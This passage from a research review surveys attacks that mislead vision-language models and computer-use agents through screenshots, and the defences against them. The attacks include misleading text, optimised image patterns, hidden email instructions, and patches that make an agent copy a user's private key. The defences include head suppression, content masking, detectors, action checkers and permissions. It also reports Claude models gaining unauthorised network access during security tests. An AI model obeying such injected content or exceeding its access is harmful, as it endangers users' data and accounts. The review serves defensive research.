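The new method was better on average, but on ViT-L, Dyslexify with its full set of pictures scored higher on RTA-100 (71.0% against 68.9%) and PAINT (76.4% against 68.9%).

The more important test for agents was on seven complete VLMs. These models often have no class token, so the researchers used the first image token instead to search for text heads. They then switched off those heads' output for all image tokens. The models had to identify the object in a picture that also contained a misleading word.

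| Model | No defence | Text heads off | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95% | 63.92% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11% | 71.69% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 64.98% | 66.11% | 1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24% | 58.47% | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07% | 53.08% | 0.01 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.35% | 46.07% | 1.73 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.24% | 49.78% | 1.53 |

The paper calls these gains substantial, but they are small compared with the 8 to 36 points of accuracy that CLIP encoders had gained from the same approach. The intervention did little harm on clean pictures, where the VLMs' accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points.

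There are several possible reasons. The first image token may be a poor substitute for a class token. Other heads may transmit the word when the usual ones are turned off, as seems to happen in language models that retrieve information from images. Or the decisive error may occur in the language model, which this intervention does not change. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that success on CLIP is a poor guide to success on a complete VLM.

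### Training a model to choose when to read

The questions for the seven VLMs came from RIO-Bench. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark because most tests of typographic attacks reward a model for ignoring text altogether. Each photograph has clean and attacked versions and comes with two questions, one about an object and one about text in the scene. For the object question, the attacker's text names a wrong object. For the text question, the attacker adds a plausible but false phrase away from the words the model needs to read. A model does well on both questions in both versions only if it can decide which text is relevant.

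The researchers tried three defences. One was a prompt that made the model reason step by step about the object. Another was training on attacked object questions alone, which teaches a model to ignore text. The third, their own, was training on attacked questions of both kinds. The results for LLaVA 1.5 7B were:

| Defence | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
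| None | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 86.1% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Trained to ignore text | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Trained on both | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Training the model to ignore text made it almost immune to attack on object questions, but reduced its reading accuracy on clean pictures by more than a third. In the 13B version, reading accuracy fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. This strongly supports the objection that suppressing text disables reading. Training on both object and reading questions avoided the loss, so a model can be robust and still read.

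The 97.9% probably overstates the protection, however. In object questions, the attack word was always one of the wrong answer options, so a trained model could learn to reject any option it saw written in the picture. Both trained models did slightly better on attacked pictures than on clean ones, which is what this shortcut would produce. The attacks in training and testing also came from the same process, which an attacker would not have to follow.

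Another approach adjusts how the encoder treats text to suit the user's request. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. Misleading labels had reduced the baseline models to 48.31% on ImageNet, and an instruction to ignore text made the encoder more resistant to them. A different instruction made it represent the text. This control would help a robot looking for a cup, but not an agent that has to read a page of reviews, one of which contains an attacker's instruction.

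### Editing suspicious text

QuISE, which Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, changes the picture rather than the model, so it also works on closed models. The VLM first lists the text it can see, while a text-recognition program locates each piece. The VLM then picks out the text that might influence its answer to the user's question. QuISE makes two copies of the picture and replaces that text with different words in each, chosen to be irrelevant to both the question and the scene. If the VLM gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original picture.

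Lu and colleagues tested this on 8,558 attacked pictures per model. The recovery rate in the table is the share of attack-caused errors that QuISE corrected, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it made wrong.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | With QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
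| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

On the same pictures, Dyslexify had a recovery rate of 57.9% and Defense-Prefix 39.3%, but they ran on different CLIP encoders, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Prompting the VLMs to inspect suspicious text before answering gave a recovery rate of at most 29.2%.

QuISE's low harm rate covers only the attacked pictures. Lu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE on clean pictures in which the answer was written in the scene, and the model kept only 80.5% of its normal score. In principle, the check on two edited copies should prevent this loss, because replacing a word the model needs should produce two different answers. Presumably the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer twice, for example by reading another word nearby. The check still helps a great deal, since the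 model kept only 40.5% of its score with one edited copy.

Requiring three copies to agree raised this to 83.2% but slightly lowered the recovery rate. Deleting the selected text protected the open models slightly better than QuISE did, by 0.9 to 2.5 points of accuracy, but left their reading scores 37 to 42 percentage points lower.

Losing a fifth of a model's reading score is a large loss for an agent that reads a new screenshot at every step. QuISE also needs several extra model calls for each question, and Lu and colleagues tested it on questions about pictures, not on injected instructions or agents. The VLM that selects the suspicious text has to read that text first, so an attacker who knew about QuISE might try to influence the selection.

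### Hiding content according to who supplied it

A text-recognition program can find words on a screen, but it can't tell whether the user, the website or a stranger wrote them. For web pages, the browser has part of this information, because each piece of content has an origin, roughly the address of the site that supplied it. Under the same-origin policy, a basic rule of browser security, a script from one site generally can't read data belonging to another.

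In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) lists embedded third-party content and user reviews among the places where injected instructions can appear. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit which origins an agent may read and act on during a task, so the model never receives embedded frames from origins unrelated to the task. Advertisements often come in such frames, so this could keep the model from seeing the kind of advertising slot that Dai and colleagues used for their optimised pictures.

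It does not remove a malicious review, which has the same origin as the shop around it. *SPIDES* (2026) gives the example of a direct message on a social network that tells an agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The message, the address and the profile share an origin, so the agent does not cross an origin boundary.

Agents also weaken the same-origin policy, because they can read one site and type into another. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrated cross-origin data theft on ChatGPT Atlas. The attack requires a successful injection, and the paper found that the other conditions for it also existed in browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity.

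#### Placeholders in the screenshot

A more precise defence labels individual parts of a page. Browsers build each page as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model, and a review normally sits in a different branch from the site's own buttons. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces every third-party element with a labelled placeholder, such as "user comment", before taking the screenshot. The agent never receives the original pixels, so it should not matter whether they contained a sentence, a QR code or an optimised pattern.

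When the agent needs information from a hidden element, it sends a question to a second, isolated model. That model can reply only with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't pass on an instruction. In the published version, the isolated model receives the element's text but not its pixels. This prevents attacks through optimised pictures, but the agent also can't find out what a hidden photograph shows.

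Nikolić and colleagues tested the method with text injections on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, and the attacks had 12 goals. Without a defence, 17% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 8% when a prompt warned the agent and none with masking. When the researchers deliberately left one malicious element visible, 6% succeeded. These rates are imprecise because there were so few goals, but masking blocks these attacks by design as long as every label is correct.

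With masking, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks on ten purpose-built websites as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the usual cost. Some tasks cost less, probably because the screen had less to distract the agent. On GitLab, four of the 41 types of task required names, email addresses or other free text from hidden elements, so the agent could do them only if the user approved each piece of text.

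The researchers needed 15 to 30 rules for each site they labelled by hand. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer the labels from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that an attacker's words could not influence it. Of the groups of elements that either Claude or the researchers marked as untrusted, Claude missed none on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab. It also hid some content unnecessarily, which accounted for 19.2% of the groups on GitLab.

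*Prismata* (Villa, Tan et al., 2026) labels sections of a page automatically while the agent works and disables buttons that the user's task does not require. Once it marks a section as user content, nothing inside that section can receive a higher level of trust. Attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Prismata works on the text of a page, not on screenshots. Villa and colleagues think the same labels could be applied to screenshots but have not tested this.

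#### Moving text without reading it

Some tasks require an agent to copy a stranger's text but not to understand it. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product description. The system hides the review from the agent and has it write a short program for its next action. The program fixes in advance what to fetch and where to put it, and ordinary software then inserts the review into the right field.

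The system also uses the masked screenshot to decide where to click. A misleading picture or icon can draw a click to the wrong place even when the agent has chosen the right action.

Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 web tasks five times with each of three recent models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the defence, the agents completed 53.55% of the tasks on average, compared with 55.12% without it. An earlier system that plans the whole task before seeing the page completed 13.17%. The defence's effect varied widely, from a gain of 20.4 points for Gemini on one site to a loss of 13.4 points in one of Claude's tests.

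The main drawback was that an average task took 426 seconds instead of about 141, although the system used only 10.3% more tokens. The researchers wrote the labels by hand and tested the system only on ordinary tasks, not against attacks, so the case for its protection depends on their formal argument and on the labels being correct.

The agents in these tests also depended on text written by other people. They requested hidden content 11 times per task on average, and 47.6% of those requests were for free text. An agent that couldn't obtain such text would fail at many common tasks. But the tested agents needed hidden content for only about a fifth of their actions.

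#### False answers and missing labels

Masking stops a stranger's content from instructing the agent, but the content can still mislead it. Nikolić and colleagues asked what an attacker could achieve with full control of the isolated model's replies. In one case, the user wanted to invite a colleague to a particular project. The agent checked the hidden project names one by one, and a false "yes" made it invite the colleague to the attacker's project instead. The reply was in the permitted format and contained no instruction, so this is closer to a typographic attack than to an injection.

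The method also depends on the page's structure, which is not always available. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) studies Android agents that receive web content through the phone's accessibility functions, and points out that defences inside a browser already have origin information. An agent that works from a screenshot of a whole desktop sees only pixels, and would need the operating system to identify which program drew each part and where that program got its content. A robot has even less information, since a camera image doesn't record who put up a sign.

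## Defences that do not depend on finding the injected region

An agent that receives only pixels needs a defence that doesn't depend on knowing who supplied each part of the screen.

One option is to check the screenshot as a whole and stop the agent if it looks like an attack. This assumes that screenshots containing attacks differ detectably from ordinary ones. Another is to train the model to ignore instructions from third parties, which assumes that it will recognise such instructions even when they differ from its training examples. Because attacks will sometimes mislead the model anyway, developers can also limit or check its actions. This doesn't require detecting the attack, but a person or program must be able to tell harmful actions from useful ones.

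### What a text-based detector can catch

Most injection detectors examine text. On a screenshot, they can check only the words that a text-recognition program has extracted.

| What the attacker puts on the screen | Can a text-based detector catch it in principle? |
|---|---|
| Visible instruction | Yes, if the program reads it correctly |
| Faint instruction | Only if the program reads text as faint as the VLM can |
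| Instruction that appears after resizing | Only if the program reads the resized copy |
| QR code | Only if software decodes it first |
| False label or misleading icon | No, because it contains no instruction |
| Optimised pattern | No, unless another program turns the picture into words |

The exception in the last row occurs in some web agents, which use a separate program to caption each picture on a page. One published attack alters product pictures so that the caption contains an instruction. A text-based detector can examine that caption.

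*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors on material from six published attacks on web agents, including VPI-Bench. The strongest text-based detector used GPT-4o to judge whether a passage contained a malicious instruction. It caught 96% of the web texts from VPI-Bench, 61% of malicious posts and comments, and 40% of the captions that contained an explicit instruction. It caught none of the 390 texts designed to influence the agent without an explicit instruction.

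It also caught only 1% of pop-ups, because surrounding text obscured the instruction. GPT-4o caught 75% when it received screenshots of the pop-ups instead, so screenshots can help detect even attacks that consist of words. But GPT-4o caught at most 3% of the altered product pictures and none of the 500 screenshots from WebInject, an attack in which a site's owner adds an optimised pattern to the page.

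The text-based detector also depended heavily on the attacker's phrasing. After the researchers rewrote the malicious posts by hand to remove the explicit instructions but keep their purpose, the detector caught 36% of them, down from 70%. Training a detector on known attacks did not solve this problem. A detector trained on the malicious posts caught 90% of other posts of the same kind but nothing from any other attack.

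Combining detectors, so that an alarm from any one of them counts, catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The combined text detectors flagged 2.48% of harmless posts and comments. That looks tolerable until one considers that a page in this dataset contained 6.7 of them on average. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 0.155

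An agent that stopped at every alarm would abandon about one harmless page in six.

### A fast detector for screenshots

Asking a large model to inspect every screenshot is slow. In April, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) published *SnapGuard*, a detector that runs on an ordinary processor and combines two simple signals. One measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screen. If g is the size of the brightness change at a pixel, the score is the variance of g:

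score = mean of g² − (mean of g)²

Ordinary web pages mix text, photographs and empty space, so they tend to score high. Du and colleagues found that pages containing attacks were often smoother. In their examples, two harmless images scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

For the other signal, SnapGuard runs text recognition on the screenshot twice, once as it is and once with the nearly white areas inverted to expose faint writing. It then searches the text for phrases that request clicks or passwords, or that are meant to override the user's instructions.

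SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. It took 1.81 seconds per image, while GPT-4o took 14.5. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. Results varied widely by type of attack. The table shows the percentage of images each detector flagged.

| Image | GPT-4o | SnapGuard |
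|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench, browser agents | 89 | 82 |
| VPI-Bench, computer-use agents | 93 | 81 |
| Malicious posts | 92 | 71 |
| Pop-ups | 84 | 70 |
| Nearly transparent form fields | 80 | 80 |
| WebInject | 0 | 53 |
| Altered product picture by itself | 4 | 75 |
| Altered product picture within a screenshot | 0 | 13 |
| Harmless picture (false alarm) | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless screenshot (false alarm) | 0 | 14 |

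GPT-4o did at least as well as SnapGuard on every attack that used written instructions. SnapGuard did better only on optimised patterns, and this advantage largely disappeared when the pattern filled only part of the screen. SnapGuard flagged 13% of screenshots containing an altered product picture and 14% of harmless ones, so it could not tell them apart. This is probably because its edge score covers the whole screen, and one picture changes the score very little.

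The 53% for WebInject may also be too high. The test screenshots came from WAInjectBench, where most of the other malicious screenshots had numbered boxes drawn around buttons and links, but the WebInject ones did not. Such boxes add sharp edges, so SnapGuard may have been partly detecting the missing boxes.

False alarms are a serious problem for an agent that takes a screenshot at every step. If 14% of harmless screenshots raised an alarm independently, 95% of tasks with 20 screenshots would have at least one false alarm. Successive screenshots look alike, so the alarms would probably cluster in fewer tasks, but an agent that stopped at every alarm would still be hard to use.

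Du and colleagues also tried text-based detectors on words extracted from the screenshots. The GPT-4o text detector caught 38% of the malicious posts and 39% of the nearly transparent form fields. In WAInjectBench, where it received the page's own text, it caught 61% and 92%. Extracting the words presumably caused much of the drop, and it took 79 seconds per screenshot with the program they used.

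SnapGuard still worked on images with added random noise. This suggests that it tolerates poor image quality, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attacker who knows what the detector measures.

### Training the model, and the rates developers report

Unlike SnapGuard, the agent's own model receives the user's request, which is needed to tell whether an instruction on the page serves the user's task. Developers can train the model on tasks in which web pages or files contain injected instructions, and reward it for finishing the user's task without following the injected instructions. Training seems necessary, since adding a warning to the system prompt had no significant overall effect in VPI-Bench.

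Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), a report on tests before release, gives detailed results for recent models. One test covered browser agents in 110 environments that were not used in the model's training. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and the attacks reached the agent through either screenshots or text read from the page.

The other test covered agents that control a graphical desktop. An automated attacker called Shade, made by the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and could refine its attacks on those same scenarios.

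Anthropic ran both tests with and without additional safeguards. The safeguards in the desktop test were probes that inspect incoming content for injected instructions. The browser test used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the number of environments or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models reasoned before acting.

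| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode | Desktop, no probes | Desktop, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2) |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) | 2.50% (6) | 1.93% (5) |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% (7) | 0% (0) | 0.18% (1) | 0.18% (1) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2) | 0% (0) | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) |

These rates are far lower than those of the 2025 agents in VPI-Bench. They are low even without the safeguards, so training is probably a large part of the reason. Reasoning also helped in some cases. Opus 5's rate in the desktop test rose from 0.18% to 3.57% without reasoning. The probes made little difference to most models on the desktop, while auto mode stopped nearly every attack in the browser.

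Even with zero successes in 110 environments, up to about 2.7% of the environments an agent might meet could still be vulnerable, assuming those tested were a random sample. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than for auto mode.

When one of Anthropic's safety filters stops a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 attacks that still succeeded, including 20 against Opus 4.8. The filters may have reacted to the more aggressive attacks, so these figures don't allow a clean comparison of the models, but an agent can evidently lose some of its protection when it hands a request to an older model.

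#### Why the number of attempts matters

A rate per attempt can look reassuring even if a persistent attacker would often get through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, a success rate of 0.07% per attempt gives an attacker about a 13% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 on the desktop. That is close to the 2 scenarios in 14 that Anthropic observed. In the browser test, the same calculation with a 2.64% rate and ten attempts gives 23%, but the attacker succeeded in only 9% of environments. The successes were concentrated in a few environments, so further attempts would mostly help the attacker there.

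The desktop results for an earlier model were much worse. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. The September test also had 14 scenarios, so the two tests may be similar enough to show real progress.

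#### How much depends on the attacker

The attack success rate also depends on how strong the attacks are. In a separate test of coding agents, Anthropic ran two versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 without probes, the original version succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and the version trained for longer succeeded in 56.87%. With probes, the stronger version's rate fell to 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan built this version for coding, so a similar effort for desktop use might raise the low rates there.

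Results from a fixed collection of attacks can change considerably when the collection is revised. The Decoder reported that the attack success rate against Opus 5 was zero in 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. In the September card, which covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks from that benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts is 4.8%.

Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the newer version of the benchmark, but 4.1% in the graphical desktop scenarios. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most others scored between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, so Claude's lead did not come from them.

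OpenAI's own tests are harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card, published in April, covered known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. That is a different risk from an attack on a browser screenshot. The same article gives 31.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 browser agent without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

Agents in Anthropic's tests saw some of the attacks in screenshots, but the card does not give separate rates for these. It describes prompt injection as hidden instructions and does not mention optimised patterns. The low rates are therefore good evidence about written instructions, including those on a screen, but not about adversarial perturbations, which may still make a model misperceive an image even if it has learned to refuse injected instructions.

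The figures for Fable 5.1 don't describe Anthropic's current best model, because the company has released newer ones since. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

### Checking an action without looking at the screen

A developer can add a checker C(b, a) that receives the user's request b and the proposed action a, but not the screenshot I, and either approves or blocks the action. An attacker who puts a sentence or an optimised pattern in the screenshot can then influence the checker only through the action, for example through the text of a message the agent is about to send. The checker should not receive the agent's explanation either, because a misled agent may explain its mistake persuasively.

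In AgentHijack, Liu and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks an agent to prepare installation instructions for a program, and a patch on a web page makes the agent propose a command that copies the user's private key. A checker that compares the user's request with the proposed command can detect the mismatch and block the command without any information about why the agent proposed it. Such a checker might have stopped many of the 20.3% of attacks that succeeded in the paper's experiments.

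Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the cheaper of two coffee machines. Machine A costs $60 and machine B costs $300, but an altered picture leads the agent to choose B. The agent proposes adding machine B to the cart, and the checker approves because the user asked for a coffee machine.

A better checker of the same kind would not help, because it would still lack the information on the screen. On another day, B might be on sale for $50, and adding it to the cart would be correct. The request and the action are the same on both days, so C(b, a) has to return the same result, even though the action is right on only one of them.

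The checker therefore needs the prices. In the shopping experiment, verifying that the chosen item met the user's conditions reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 12%. But a checker that reads the whole page is exposed to the same attacker as the agent. It would be safer for ordinary software to extract the two prices and give them to the checker as numbers, as long as the attacker can't alter the prices or the program that reads them.

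Combining safeguards helps less when they fail on the same attacks. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat auto mode's probes and its action classifier independently. Probes that missed 20% of attacks and a classifier that missed 10% would together miss 2% if their failures were unrelated, but up to 10% if they failed on the same attacks. An altered product picture might well get past both, because it contains no instruction and leads to an ordinary purchase.

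### Confirmation, permissions and isolation

User confirmation can catch some wrong choices that a checker without access to the screen would miss, because a person who sees "machine B, $300" before paying will probably notice the mistake. This works only if the price comes from the checkout page rather than from the agent, which may have confused the two machines' prices, as sometimes happened in the shopping experiment.

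Confirmation also takes the user's time. If an agent asks about every click, people are likely to approve its requests without reading them, so it makes more sense to ask only before payments, messages, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

Narrow permissions protect the user even when nobody is supervising the agent. In an example from Anthropic's card, an agent summarising an inbox reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward internal messages. The card notes that any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed. An agent that only summarises emails doesn't need permission to send them, and without that permission the attack fails whatever the model saw. But an agent that writes replies needs to both read and send emails, and emails were a particularly effective way to attack such an agent in VPI-Bench.

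A spending limit of $100 would stop the agent from buying a $300 coffee machine, but not from choosing a $75 machine over a $60 one.

Developers can also run the agent on an isolated machine that contains no valuable files and that they can reset after each task. Some of the attacks in AgentHijack deleted a folder or stopped a network service, which would do little damage on such a machine. But isolation does not protect the accounts the agent is logged in to, so an attacker who hijacks an agent with access to the user's email can use that email too.

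The isolation may also be weaker than the developer believes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the misconfigured test environments allowed it. These incidents did not involve prompt injection, but the same mistake would let a hijacked agent reach the internet.

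## Whether this knowledge helps attackers more: the argument and its premises

Attackers and defenders can read the same papers about where a model is sensitive. The argument that attackers gain more from them has four premises:

1. Knowing where a model is sensitive makes attacks more successful.
2. Attackers can learn this from open models and use it against closed ones.
3. Defenders can't use it equally well, because an agent has to keep reading the screen and a defence has to survive attackers who adapt to it.
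4. Publication gives attackers something they could not easily find out themselves.

If all four premises are true, publication helps attackers more than defenders. The premise about defenders is necessary because research that makes attacks slightly stronger could still be worth publishing if it makes defences much stronger.

The argument also treats knowing "where" a model is sensitive as one kind of knowledge. An attacker can use spatial localisation to choose which regions of an image to alter, and component localisation to choose which attention heads to influence. A premise can hold for one and fail for the other.

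### Whether knowing the place makes attacks stronger

Knowing which regions matter makes some attacks stronger, but not by much. In the two tests where Kwak and colleagues isolated the effect of SAGA's choice of regions, it added 2 to 5 percentage points. Ai and colleagues also found that HardPatch worked better on sensitive regions than on random ones.

Attackers have made much less use of knowledge about a network's components. The nearest example is *V-Attack* (2025), which targets value features, the content vectors that attention heads combine. Image tokens pick up information from the rest of the picture as they pass through the encoder, whereas value features reportedly keep more local detail, so attacking value features can change the meaning of one part of a picture more precisely. But every attention layer has value features, so the attacker doesn't need to know which heads do what.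 CrossMPI targeted particular layers, but on one model this made a difference of only one to three points.

### The warning about text-reading heads

Hufe and colleagues warned that attackers might use their findings to craft images that make the text-reading heads, which Dyslexify switches off, attend more to the picture, "making typographic attacks even more effective".

Their experiments support half of this warning. Raising the heads' attention to the image made misleading text more effective, but they did this by editing the model's attention weights, whereas an outside attacker can change only the pixels.

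No published study appears to have tested whether an attacker could produce the same effect through pixels. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It describes an attack that alters an image so that CLIP's last layer gives less attention to chosen image tokens, while barely changing those tokens' content. The attack aims to cause failures when a VLM compresses its image tokens to save computation. Someone with an encoder's weights can therefore influence its attention through pixels. However, this attack lowers attention instead of raising it, and it doesn't target the heads that read text.

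The gain from raising attention might also be small, because these heads already respond strongly to text. Hufe and colleagues found that the highest-scoring head in their smallest encoder consistently gave more attention to an image when it contained added words. Iranmanesh and Liu cite such heads to explain why stickers mislead robots that use CLIP, but their attack needed only a sticker with an object's name on it.

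A defender could use the same attention head to detect text in images, without switching it off. The head's attention was higher for a random picture with added text than for a random picture without it 88.7% of the time. Some of the original pictures also scored high, and these tended to contain watermarks or copyright tags. This kind of detector would suit a system that sorts photographs better than a computer-use agent, since almost every screenshot contains text.

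### From open models to closed ones

Maps of sensitive regions transfer fairly well from open models to closed ones, as SAGA showed on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But an attacker also needs a pattern that works on the closed model, and a good location doesn't guarantee that. According to *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attacker can craft an image on an open model and use it against any system with the same architecture or vision encoder. In *Hidden Tail* (2025), however, images made to draw extremely long answers from one version of Qwen2.5-VL did not transfer to a smaller or larger version, or to models from three other developers.

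The two findings are probably compatible. An image that misleads a vision encoder may mislead many systems built on it, but whether it can make a model write without stopping also depends on the language model behind the encoder. The failed transfer of malicious image patches between Llama models suggests that an attacker who wants an agent to output an exact command faces the same difficulty.

Knowledge of attention heads transfers less well between models. Each head belongs to one network, so a list of heads from one encoder can't simply be applied to another. At most, an attacker could guess that a closed model has similar heads somewhere.

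Even that guess may be wrong. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched twice for text-reading heads in the vision encoders of three open VLMs. The two searches found almost the same heads in the Gemma and Qwen models. In the InternVL model, they agreed completely in the shallowest layer where they selected heads, but in the deepest, only a quarter of the heads that either search selected appeared in both. Switching off the selected heads in that model barely changed its accuracy. Without access to the weights, an attacker can't tell which of these models a closed model resembles.

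### What defenders gain and what it costs them

Defenders can edit the model, which an outside attacker can't do however much research they read. This is a large advantage on CLIP. Liu and colleagues found text-reading heads in five encoders without labels or added text, and switched them off. Average accuracy on pictures with realistic misleading text rose from 57.7% to 75.3%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one point.

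They also switched off random sets of the same number of heads, with 20 sets for each encoder. The average effect ranged from a loss of 5.1 points on one encoder to a gain of 7.9 on another, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 4 to 12 points. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from knowing which heads to switch off. No published attack has shown a comparable benefit from knowing which heads to target.

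In complete VLMs, most of this advantage disappears. On RIO-Bench's easy and medium questions about attacked pictures, switching off the selected heads in the Gemma model worked about as well as switching off random heads in the same layers. On the hard questions, it gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166, a gain of less than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that their selection beats a random one in VLMs. The comparison is rough because they tried only one random set for each difficulty level, but it gives defenders of agents little to rely on.

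Liu and colleagues acknowledge that switching off these heads also impairs legitimate reading, but they did not measure how much. They also tested a version that switches off a head only when it is more active than it normally is on pictures without text. This version kept most of the protection and reduced the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points, a clear improvement for photographs. On a computer screen, however, the text would presumably trigger the switch almost all the time, and the agent would lose much of its ability to read.

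A defender would often prefer to suppress only the part of the image that contains the suspicious text. Liu and colleagues tried to use the heads to find that part. A method based on one average "text" direction per head located the text little better than chance and did not restore accuracy. Probes that were each sensitive to particular words located it much better. Identifying the heads could therefore eventually help locate text in the image, but a defender would still need to know who wrote it.

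For web pages, the browser can often supply that information. Masking systems that replace third-party content with placeholders rely on a page's structure and origin, so they don't need research on which regions most influence a model. Defenders may therefore gain little from published maps of sensitive regions, yet still know more about a page's regions than the attacker does.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

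A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers know about it. Hufe and colleagues describe testing with adaptive attacks as standard practice, citing *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2020 paper by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues. They made an exception for Dyslexify because attackers can't optimise written words with gradients.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that adaptive attacks don't require gradients. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in text, using gradients, automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

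Two of the defences used special prompts to keep the model focused on the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the automated search 96%. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

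These experiments did not use images or test defences that switch off attention heads. But a misleading word on a sticker is also text, so a similar search might work on it. Attackers could also do better against defences based on attention heads. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, one protected encoder still chose the attacker's word for 14.4% of the pictures in RTA-100, compared with 42.0% before the defence was added. Nobody had designed those pictures to get around the defence.

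Liu and colleagues call their method a static defence against a static family of attacks. The heads they found respond to the general shape of writing, even when the letters are scrambled, so changing only the wording or typeface would probably not get an attack past the defence. They consider it plausible that an attack could succeed by using text unlike ordinary print or by working through heads the defence leaves on.

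This evidence supports the claim that published defences are weaker than they look. It doesn't show that localisation is the reason, since Nasr and colleagues broke defences that didn't use it. The evidence also applies less to defences that hide third-party content from the agent or restrict the agent's permissions, because none of the 12 did either and those measures don't depend on recognising an attack.

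### Why the published gains can't be subtracted

On average, SAGA succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the best earlier attacks, while concept localisation raised the accuracy of CLIP encoders on RTA-100 by about 17 points. These figures measure attack success and encoder accuracy respectively, so the difference between them doesn't show that defenders are 10 points ahead.

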